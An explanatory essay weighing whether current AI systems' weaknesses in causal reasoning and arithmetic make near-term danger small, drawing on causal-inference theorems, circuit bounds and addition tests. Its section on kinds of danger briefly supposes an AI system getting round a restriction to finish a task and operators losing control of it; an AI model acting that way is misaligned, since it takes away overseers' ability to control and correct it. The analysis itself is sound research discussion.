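# Causal Understanding and Arithmetic in Current AI Systems, and What Their Limits Mean for Near-Term Danger

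## The argument from AI's weaknesses, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next. Their developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. The resulting systems answer questions, write software and operate other programs, and people disagree about how dangerous they could become and how soon. One argument for expecting little danger in the near term starts from what these systems do badly. It runs in three steps:

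1. Current AI systems lack causal understanding and basic arithmetic.
2. Doing serious harm requires those abilities.
3. So the danger from AI in the near term is small.

The second step is the linking premise. Without it, the first is only a remark about machines that are bad at something.

Serious research supports both halves of the first step. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) wrote that the learning systems of the time relied almost entirely on statistics and "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection". In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that leading models of 2025 made more mistakes adding two numbers as the numbers grew longer. Neither paper draws the conclusion about danger. Pearl was writing about how to build human-level AI, and Bie and colleagues used addition to study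 wider problems of reliability.

Each step needs its own evidence. Tests of models and studies of their internal workings bear on the first. The second needs evidence about what harmful acts involve and what harm AI systems have already done, because a test score can show only whether a model has an ability, not whether harmful acts require it. The third step concerns the next few years, so even if both premises hold today, it follows only if the weaknesses last that long. If the argument fails, the danger may still be small for other reasons.

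The argument can also fail in a less obvious way, if its premises are about different things. "AI systems lack basic arithmetic" might be true of a model that has to answer at once, while "serious harm requires basic arithmetic" might be true only of a whole system, including any calculator it can use. Both premises would then be true, but the conclusion would not follow.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

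A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, or a group of up to three digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which each run passes the text through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

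People add long numbers from the right, because carries travel leftward, but a model writes its answer from the left. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1,000, so changing the last digit of the problem can change the first digit of the answer. A model that writes only the answer therefore has to work out the carries before it writes anything. Splitting numbers into tokens adds another complication. Bie and colleagues explain that GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three counted from the left, so 1234567 arrives as 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 arrives as 234 and 567. The final 7s belong in the same column but are in tokens of different lengths.

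A direct answer is one that a model gives without writing out any steps first. The model must compute the first token of a direct answer in a single pass through its layers.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, loosens that limit. The model writes intermediate steps, and each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only a restricted class of problems in one pass, roughly those that many simple operations can solve in parallel. If it may write T intermediate steps, it can in principle solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, including problems whose operations must be done in sequence.

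*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning steps. In one task, the input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the answer is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. The team trained small transformers to write down the running result after each rearrangement. The transformers were right at every length tried, from 8 rearrangements to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the team erased the written steps before the final answer. The team then erased the reasoning of openly available models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not reduce accuracy, presumably because one of them often stated the answer, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing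 all the reasoning.

The models in that second experiment had at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the size of the loss may not be the same in the largest systems. The theorems in the same paper hold for any transformer, but they cover only some kinds of problems, and only as the inputs keep growing. Bie and colleagues point out that a transformer can, in principle, do addition exactly. When a model adds badly, the more likely cause is what it learned in training.

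The third condition is tool use, in which the model hands part of the task to another program, such as a calculator or an interpreter for Python code, and continues from the result. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues in general terms for why this helps. One call to a program can return a result that the model would otherwise have to produce token by token, so under any fixed limit on length, the model can reach some answers only with the tool. The model can also use a program to check an answer it has worked out itself. An AI agent is a model that uses tools repeatedly and sees the result of each action before it takes the next.

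How much the condition matters is plain from a single experiment. Bie and colleagues asked several models for the sum of two numbers with the instruction "Write just the answer", using 100 problems at each length from 1 digit to 100. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model but one. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, which usually wrote a short Python script and reported the output. Its few remaining errors came when it did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly. So "Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably add long numbers" was true of the model by itself and close to false of the same model with Python. (The instruction does not guarantee a direct answer, either. Some of these models can reason out of the user's sight before they reply, and an instruction about the form of the reply need not switch that off.)

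AI systems do not develop abilities in the same order as people. The argument from weakness is attractive because people learn arithmetic before advanced mathematics, so someone who cannot add will not be proving theorems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls the abilities of AI systems "jagged". It reports that in 2025 the best systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A failure at a simple task is therefore weak evidence about a hard one, unless the hard task contains the simple one and the system has no other way to do it.

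### Three levels of causal question

"Causal understanding" covers more than one ability too. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, according to the information needed to answer them.

The lowest level is association, or what seeing one thing tells us about another. For example, a shop might notice that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold. We can answer questions at this level with enough records of past cases, without any knowledge of causes.

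The next level is intervention, which covers questions such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its price. Old sales records may mislead, because whatever made the price high in the past, such as a shortage, may also have affected sales. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x from outside, which a randomised experiment measures directly.

Counterfactuals are at the top, and they concern a particular case that has already turned out one way. Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary; what would he earn if he had finished? In symbols this is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. Experiments do not settle such questions, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time.

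Someone who can answer questions at the counterfactual level can also answer those about interventions and associations, but the reverse does not hold. Pearl stresses that no amount of passive observation can answer the higher-level questions without assumptions about causes. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses these levels, which it calls seeing, doing and imagining. It matches seeing with ordinary pattern-learning from data, and doing with programs that try out options and learn from the payoffs. An AI agent that can act and watch the results therefore has access to a kind of information that a fixed set of passive observations does not supply.

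### A worked example: kidney stones

A British study of kidney-stone treatments, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), makes the gap between seeing and doing concrete. Two of its groups had 350 patients each. One group had open surgery (treatment A) and the other had a keyhole operation through a small puncture (treatment B). Treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or measured less than 2 millimetres. The essay *Confounding* sets out the results by size of stone:

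| | A: open surgery | B: keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment B looks better across all patients, but A did better with both small and large stones. This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, arose because doctors used open surgery (A) mainly for large stones, which are harder to treat with either method. Three quarters of the patients in group A had large stones, compared with less than a quarter in group B. Stone size is a confounder, meaning that it affects both which treatment patients receive and how well they do.

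Suppose a hospital wants to know what would happen if every patient had treatment A. That is a question about intervention, and the 78% in the bottom row does not answer it, because that figure gives large stones the weight they had among the patients whom doctors picked for A. The adjustment formula uses the weight they have among all patients:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

In words: take the success rate of treatment x within each group z, multiply it by the share of all patients who belong to that group, and add up the results. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). That gives

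- for A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.833
- for B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.779

After adjustment A comes out ahead, at about 83% against 78%, which is almost exactly the raw comparison turned round.

A structural causal model shows what the formula does. It has one equation for each variable, stating how its causes produce it. Here stone size depends on the patient's history, treatment depends on stone size and anything else that affects the doctor's choice, and success depends on treatment, stone size and chance. To compute do(A), we replace the equation for treatment with "treatment = A" and leave the other equations unchanged. Stone size then no longer influences which treatment a patient gets. This step assumes that the other equations still hold when the policy changes, so that open surgery on a small stone works as well under the new policy as under the old.

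The causal knowledge in this example comes from outside the table. Suppose the counts were the same, but the rows recorded whether the patient bled lightly or heavily during the operation. Bleeding would be a result of the treatment and part of how the treatment affects success, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect that the hospital wants to measure. If nothing else influenced both treatment and success, the bottom row would be right, and the correct answer would be the opposite of the original one even though the numbers are identical. Pearl notes that for a model of this shape the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions. *Confounding* adds that, in the real study, an experienced surgeon may have been available for only some patients, which could have affected both the choice of operation and its success. Adjusting for that might reverse the ranking again.

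Knowing the effect of an intervention still leaves counterfactual questions open, such as whether open surgery would have worked for a patient with a large stone whose keyhole operation failed. Among patients with large stones, open surgery succeeds in 73.0% of cases and keyhole surgery in 68.8%. Open surgery might have cured every patient whom keyhole surgery failed. Or it might cure everyone whom keyhole surgery cures and only a few more. In that case, the extra 4.3 percentage points all come from the 31.3% whom keyhole surgery fails, and open surgery would have cured about 14% of them. Both possibilities fit the table. A large randomised trial would pin down the two success rates, but the share of failed keyhole patients whom open surgery would have cured could still be anywhere from about 14% to 100%.

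### What "understanding" could mean

The kidney-stone data probably appeared in the training data of almost every current language model, since textbooks often use the example. If a model answers that open surgery is better after adjustment, the answer may come from working through the data or from repeating training text. Whether the model *understands* the example depends on which of three meanings of the word we use.

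In the first sense, a system understands causes if it gives right answers in new cases. The evidence is its behaviour on questions that cannot have been in the training data, on familiar problems with the causal structure changed (bleeding in place of stone size, for example), and on tasks in which an agent has to find a cause by experiment. It is hard to make sure that the cases are new in the way that matters. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey of such tests, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) warn that many are multiple-choice, which lets a model succeed through superficial shortcuts. They also point out that advanced models do very well on a popular set of counterfactual questions, but that each question typically changes a single premise, so the results reveal little about long, complicated situations with several causes.

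A stricter sense of causal understanding requires an internal model of causes, which represents the variables and how they affect one another, and which the network uses to reach its answers. Good performance is only indirect evidence of such a model, because a large set of shortcuts can produce the same performance over a limited range of cases. To get more direct evidence, researchers look for activity inside the network that tracks a particular variable, alter that activity, and see whether the answer changes as a causal model would predict. Finding the activity is not enough, because a network may carry information that it never uses. A mathematical proof could also provide evidence, if it showed that no system could do well under enough changed conditions without encoding the causes.

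The third sense is humanlike comprehension, meaning a grasp of words and events like the one people have. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through mechanisms unlike ours, and proposes studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. The magazine's introduction to the interview mentions a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics. The horse, Clever Hans, was picking up unintended cues from its questioners. Quanta Magazine says the difference between reasoning and text that looks like reasoning matters in practice because it determines how far people can trust a system. That is a fair point, but the first sense already covers the practical part of it, since Clever Hans was untrustworthy because he failed when the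 cues went away. We can assess the argument about danger without knowing whether anything in a language model resembles human comprehension, unless someone can show that a particular harm depends on it.

### Near-term danger, and three sorts of it

"Near-term" has no fixed meaning in these discussions, but a reasonable reading is roughly the next three years, to about the end of 2029. Evidence about present systems is still somewhat relevant over that period. But developers will release many new models in that time, so anyone who relies on a present weakness has to give a reason to expect it to persist.

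Danger also comes in different sorts. One is deliberate misuse, where a person uses an AI system to commit fraud, break into computers or work towards a weapon. Another is accidents, where a system makes a mistake and people suffer because they relied on it or because it acted before anyone could step in. A system may also act against its operators' wishes, for instance by getting round a restriction to finish a task. In the extreme case, its operators lose control of it and have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues group accidents and loss of control together as malfunctions, but I separate them here because a lack of ability can cause an accident, while escaping control takes a good deal of ability. Their review also covers systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's capacity to think for themselves. Those effects build up from widespread use and are mostly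 separate from the question of whether AI systems are able to do serious harm.

The linking premise means something different for each kind of danger. For misuse, it has to mean that the people involved cannot use their own knowledge and ordinary software to make up for what the model lacks. For accidents, it would have to mean that a system needs causal understanding to do damage by mistake. For a system that acts against its operators, it means that getting past them takes planning, and that planning requires knowing what one's actions will cause, which is a question at Pearl's second level.

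## Mathematical results on what can be learned from text

A system that learns from text could fail at causal questions or arithmetic because the text lacks the information needed to answer them, or because the network cannot do the computation in the steps it has. Mathematicians have proved theorems about both problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) point out that someone who has only observations cannot make up for missing information about interventions with more computing time, memory or observations.

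### What observation leaves open

Their main result, the causal hierarchy theorem, is that for almost any structural causal model, complete knowledge at one of Pearl's levels leaves some question at a higher level open. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

For example, suppose a hidden fair coin U comes up 0 or 1, and two lamps, X and Y, have the value 1 when they are on. In the first world, the coin controls both lamps, so X = U and Y = U. In the second world, the coin controls lamp X, which controls lamp Y, so X = U and Y = X.

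| | First world: X = U, Y = U | Second world: X = U, Y = X |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing both lamps off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of seeing both lamps on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

In either world, someone who only watches sees both lamps on half the time and both off the other half, so no number of observations can tell the two worlds apart. Forcing lamp X on can. In the first world, Y still follows the coin and is on half the time, while in the second, Y is always on.

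The proof uses much the same trick. Given any model whose variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues build a second one in which a single hidden variable produces everything we observe, so that none of the observed variables affects any other. The two models predict the same observations but different effects of interventions. If the variables are all independent, one can add a dependence that observation does not reveal. So without assumptions, observations never determine the effects of all interventions, which *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also states. The word "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals.

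A lack of correlation doesn't show that a treatment has no effect, either. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the records show no relation between a treatment and recovery. The treatment may do nothing, but the same records could also come from a world where treatment and recovery depend on two hidden coin flips for each patient. In that world, patients get the treatment only when their coins match, and they recover if the first coin is 1. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is 0 and second is 1, but they never receive it because their coins don't match. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters, but this can't be learned from the records.

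Causal inference from observations is still possible, but the theorem implies that it requires adding causal knowledge to the records. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not make such inference impossible, and much of their own work concerns the assumptions that allow it. The kidney-stone calculation relied on assumptions of that kind.

### Text contains other people's experiments

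Language models learn from text rather than lamp readings, and people write about what happened when they did things. If the record of the two lamps includes the sentence "When the electrician forced lamp X on, lamp Y stayed off," a reader can rule out the second world without touching a lamp, because somebody else already has. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies, because the data now contain information from the second level.

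Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. In their example, a scientist can work out from measurements and suitable assumptions that higher altitude makes the air colder, but anyone can read the same fact on Wikipedia. They do not think reading it amounts to understanding. In their view, language models recite causal facts that other people have discovered, as a parrot repeats words.

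"Causal Parrots" uses two causal models, one describing the world and the other describing a process that produces statements about the first. Ordinary observations of the second model then contain answers to questions about interventions in the first. The paper conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the answer was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error.

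This is a conjecture, and Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to prove. A proof would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text, showing that repeating those facts minimises training error, and showing that models do repeat them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and tested only the third. Some of their results fit the conjecture poorly. They gave models short causal chains with invented names, such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and asked whether the first thing caused the last. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly, though its training text contained nothing about what a Quab causes. However, the questions stated each link in the chain, so GPT-4 had to combine the links logically but did not have to find out what causes what.

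*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can learn causal strategies from passive data. It compares the problem to that of a student who has only read about past experiments and then has to do new ones. The paper starts by distinguishing passive data from observational data, since a scientific paper reports an experiment even if the reader had no part in it.

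Researchers trained an agent solely by having it imitate records of an expert at work. Each record covered a new system of five variables, A to E, with its own causal links. The expert set each variable in turn, observed what happened to the others, and then chose the intervention that would make one particular variable as large as possible. In all the training systems, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. The researchers then tested the agent on systems in which E depended mainly on D. The agent ran its experiments, found the new link and used it, and its rewards were close to the best possible. Its actions also matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far.

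That agent cannot have recited the fact that D affects E, because its training data did not contain it. In a sense the agent recited a procedure instead, as a defender of the parrot thesis could point out. But a procedure that can discover causal facts nobody has written down is much more useful than a stock of old facts, and people learn much of their experimental method the same way.

The team got a similar result with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. The model had to work out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture decided which object in a game earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of those properties. It found the third, but only when the examples came with explanations or written reasoning.

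Lampinen and colleagues used small systems without feedback loops, and their agents had only a few possible experiments to choose from. The agents also had to intervene at test time, because observation alone was not enough. The team does not claim that passive learning is as good as learning by acting. The result shows that passive training does not in principle prevent a system from discovering causes, but how well current models do so is an empirical question.

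Developers can also create new text to train models on. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), language models wrote simulated causal systems as computer programs. Changing a line of a program and running it gives the right answer to a question about an intervention, and the same method answers counterfactual questions. Models trained on these answers became better at causal questions about medical material they had not seen, and at tests other researchers had built.

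### A claimed proof that training cannot teach causal discovery

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) make a much stronger claim in a May 2026 preprint, *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*. They argue that the usual ways of adapting a language model, including further training on correct answers, training on preferences between answers, and examples in the prompt, cannot teach it to tell similar causal structures apart, however large the model or its training set. They argue that an agent can overcome this limit by intervening.

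Their theorem concerns a predictor that gives each possible answer a score, s = ⟨w, φ⟩. Here φ is a fixed list of features of the question and answer, and w is a list of learned weights whose overall size is at most B. If two answers have nearly the same features, with a similarity of at least 1 − δ, then

s(first answer) − s(second answer) ≤ Bκ√(2δ),

where κ is a limit on the size of the features. The reason is simple. The difference between the scores is the weights multiplied by the difference between the features, and neither of those can be large. When a problem has many variables, two similar causal graphs have almost the same description in words, so δ is tiny and the scores nearly coincide.

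The inequality is correct, but it does not support the claim about language models. It assumes that the features stay fixed, which is roughly true only of "lazy" training, where the network's parameters hardly move, so it does not cover networks that learn new features. It also limits only the size of the gap between two scores, not its direction, and a small gap in the right direction still gives the right answer.

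Roy and Parbhoo's main illustration has a more basic problem. They compare a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, and wrongly say that the two are not Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply different patterns of independence. Both imply that V₁ and V₃ are independent once we know V₂, so they are equivalent under the paper's own definition. Nobody, whatever their training, could tell the two apart from a list of correlations and independencies. As with the two lamps, this limit is not specific to neural networks.

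The proposed workaround is also weaker than it sounds. Its "interventions" are questions to a language model, such as whether V₃ would change if someone set V₁, rather than experiments. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. The information about interventions therefore comes from the assumption that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time.

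The guarantee of success cannot be right as stated. With eight candidate graphs and a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula implies that one question is enough to find the correct graph with a probability of at least 92%. But a single yes-or-no answer can lead to at most two of the eight graphs, so the method would find the right one no more than a quarter of the time. It may well work with more questions.

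In the preprint's experiments, the procedure raised one model's F1 score from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100 on problems with up to six variables, but a small model with ordinary training on correct answers had already reached 92.0. The harder test has 7 to 24 variables, and the correct answer to every question in it is "no". A program that always answered "no" would get full marks, so results on this test are weak evidence about causal discovery. The preprint is therefore not good evidence of a limit that training cannot overcome.

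### What an agent must know to cope with change

The theorems so far concern whether training can supply causal knowledge. Others assume that an agent already performs well and show what it must have learned.

In the two-lamp example, suppose we tell an agent that somebody is about to force lamp X on, then offer it a choice between a certain 75 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if lamp Y is on. The ticket is worth 50 cents in the first world and a dollar in the second, so the agent should take the money in the first and the ticket in the second. An agent that chooses well in whichever world it is in must have information that it could not have got from watching the lamps.

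With more offers, we can read off exactly what the agent knows. Call the chance that Y is on when someone forces X on p. We now tell the agent that someone will force X on with probability q, and will otherwise force Y on directly. The ticket is worth

q·p + (1 − q) = 1 − q(1 − p).

This falls below 75 cents when q rises above 1/(4(1 − p)). If the agent switches from the ticket to the money at q = 1/2, then p must be 1/2. We have learned the effect of an intervention just by watching what the agent chooses.

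In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use this kind of reasoning to prove a general theorem about local changes to an environment, which alter one variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value. If we know an agent's best decision under every mixture of such changes, we can reconstruct the whole causal graph, and all its probabilities, for the variables that influence the agent's payoff. A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If an agent's regret, the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible, is never more than δ, we can reconstruct an approximate causal model. For small δ, the model's errors are at most proportional to δ, though it may leave out some weak causal links.

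The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under local changes to every variable in the environment, including variables that it cannot see. It knows which change has happened.
- Its decision does not affect the environment. It is making something like a diagnosis or a bet, and not a move in a game. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would hold without this condition, but they did not prove it.
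- At least some changes in the environment alter the best decision.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable matters to the outcome but never to the expected payoff.

Telling the agent what has changed makes the result stronger. An agent that copes without being told could also cope if it were told, so it must know at least as much as an agent that needs to be told.

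The theorem implies that an agent that has not learned a good approximate causal model will do badly under some local change. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this means that an agent with only passive observations and no causal assumptions cannot be reliable under all such changes. This limit supports people who doubt that pattern-learning alone leads to robust AI.

But the theorem only limits how wide a range of changes an agent can handle without a causal model. It does not identify the change that will cause trouble, or show that the agent will ever meet it. If nobody interferes with the lamps, an agent that sees lamp X can predict lamp Y perfectly from the correlation, without knowing what causes what. A system can likewise be very good at a narrow task, as long as conditions stay close to those it learned in. So the theorem does not show that a system needs a full causal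 model to do one particular thing, harmful or otherwise. It also counts against the sceptic in one respect, because it implies that a system that copes with a wide range of changes has learned a good deal about causes, however it was trained.

A later result concerns new goals instead of new conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can reach many different goals in one environment, including goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence. Its chance of success on each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They show how to work out from the agent's choices the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the estimate is at most

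√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition that happens half the time, if an agent never fails on goals of up to 51 steps, its behavior reveals the probability to within 0.10. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.14. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned how its environment works if it can pursue long goals. The team also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that violated the method's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

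The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent can fully observe and in which it can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues also found that an agent pursuing only immediate goals need not have learned a world model.

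These agents don't need to learn a full causal model. They need to know what their own actions lead to, which is a kind of causal knowledge. But if two features of the environment always change together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which one causes the other to change. It would need to know only if somebody changed the environment. Coping with new conditions therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar conditions. An AI agent that carries out long plans on ordinary computer systems may need only the smaller amount.

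### Arithmetic and the depth of a network

Arithmetic problems contain all the information needed to solve them. Two numbers, for example, determine their sum. Computation could still be a limit, because a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to compute each token.

Computer scientists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations have to happen one after another. Researchers usually bound what transformers can compute with a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use threshold gates, which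 output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. If the precision of the numbers inside a transformer grows only slowly with the length of the input, everything the transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰.

Addition needs no more depth than that, even though a carry can travel through every column. A column starts a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and passes on a carry from the right if they add up to exactly 9. A carry therefore reaches a given column if some column to its right starts one and all the columns in between pass it on. A circuit can check every column, and every possible starting point, at the same time. In 555 + 445, the units start a carry (5 + 5 = 10) and the other two columns pass it on (5 + 4 = 9), so the answer begins with an extra 1. In 555 + 444, no column starts a carry.

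Multiplication is harder because it involves counting. For example, putting a zero between neighboring digits in the list 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 1000101. Multiplying this by 1010101 gives 1010203020201, and the middle pair of digits, 03, is the number of ones in the list. Fixed-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates need an enormous number of gates to count like this as the lists get longer. Threshold gates make counting easy and let fixed-depth circuits add all the rows of a long multiplication at once, so multiplication is in TC⁰ too.

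The usual bound on transformers therefore rules out neither operation, so it does not show that language models are incapable of arithmetic by design. A stricter bound does rule out multiplication in one case. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that if precision stays fixed as the input grows, threshold gates add no computational power, and a transformer cannot multiply ever longer numbers in one pass. Even when an operation is in TC⁰, a particular network may be unable to perform it because it has too few layers or is too narrow for numbers of a given length.

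Some problems do seem to need more than one pass. One is He and colleagues' task of combining a long list of rearrangements, which lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a larger class that theorists expect to be different. Written reasoning lets a model do a task like that, which it probably cannot do in a single pass. In arithmetic, written reasoning mainly helps by making each step easy. A model that writes out an addition from right to left needs only two digits and a carry at each column, however long the numbers are.

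Working step by step makes the output longer and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products, before any addition. If a model got each product right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 400 right only about 67% of the time.

That leaves learning as the main difficulty. A proof that some setting of a network's parameters would add correctly does not show that training will find that setting, or help anyone certify that a trained network has found it. Experiments in training networks to multiply, described in a later section, support this. For addition, one reason may be that long carries are rare in random examples. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a carry passes through five columns in a row only once in 100,000 tries. Among a million random sums of six-digit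 numbers, only four or five would have a carry that starts in the units and runs all the way to the front. A network that handled short carries and ignored long ones would make almost no mistakes on such examples, so training would do little to correct it, and it would still get sums like 555,555 + 444,445 wrong.

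## Tests of arithmetic

If training does little to correct a network that mishandles long carries, carrying mistakes should appear in trained models. Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from their test of addition and found many carrying mistakes, along with a second kind that has more to do with how models read numbers.

### How models get long sums wrong

The test used random pairs of numbers of equal length and six models that companies had released to the public. The marking was lenient, since a reply containing several numbers counted as right if any of them was the correct sum. Even so, most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

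One common mistake is misalignment, where a model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. A model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 instead, and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum, which a random answer would do only about 0.002% of the time.

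The other common mistake is a close carry error, in which a model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so a model that misses the carry begins its answer with 2 instead of 3.

Misaligned numbers and carry errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and occasionally ran to thousands of digits.

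The way a model splits numbers into tokens explains part of the misalignment. GPT-5 tokenizes digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o also seem to group digits in threes, and when they misaligned numbers, the shift was most often three places. The Gemini and Gemma models seem to tokenize each digit separately, and their shift was usually one place. But grouping can't be the whole cause, because the single-digit models made more misalignment errors overall.

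For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a simple error model. Suppose a language model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened in the other columns. If a sum has n borderline columns, the chance of getting all of them right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so about 19% of columns are borderline. (Carries from the right change which columns are borderline, but not their average number.) A 100-digit sum therefore has about 19. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of borderline columns, it gets 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 83% of 100-digit sums right. At the same error rate, it gets about 15% of 1,000-digit sums right, because they have about 190 borderline columns. To get 99% of 100-digit sums right, the model could make at most about one mistake per 1,900 borderline columns.

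To check this, the team picked sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of them a model got past before its first carry error. The counts were close to what independent coin flips would give, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models did better than predicted on the last borderline column. The formula also leaves out misalignment, so it covers only a minority of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes.

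The error model changes how a falling accuracy curve should be interpreted. A model that gets a sixth of its 100-digit sums wrong may still be handling 99 out of 100 of the hardest columns correctly. This is a weakness, since a pocket calculator handles all of them. Bie and colleagues conclude that training has not led these models to a reliable method of addition. The evidence supports that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that the models have no method.

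### Direct answers from newer models

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. For more recent ones, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, measured accuracy on 1,000 problems of each type with written reasoning switched off. The prompt included ten solved examples. One task was to multiply two 4-digit numbers, which few people could do in their heads, and another was to work out an expression with five to seven nested operations. These are some of the results:

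| Model | 4-digit multiplication | Nested operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a ranking, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. For most models, they ensured a direct answer by starting the response with "Answer:" themselves. The interfaces of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not allow this, so the figures for these three models are less certain.

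Still, the differences are too large to ignore. GPT-5.5 got nearly every multiplication right, while GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, got two thirds of them wrong. Qwen3.5-397B was almost perfect at multiplication but failed four out of five nested expressions. Even when we look only at direct answers, arithmetic is evidently not a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

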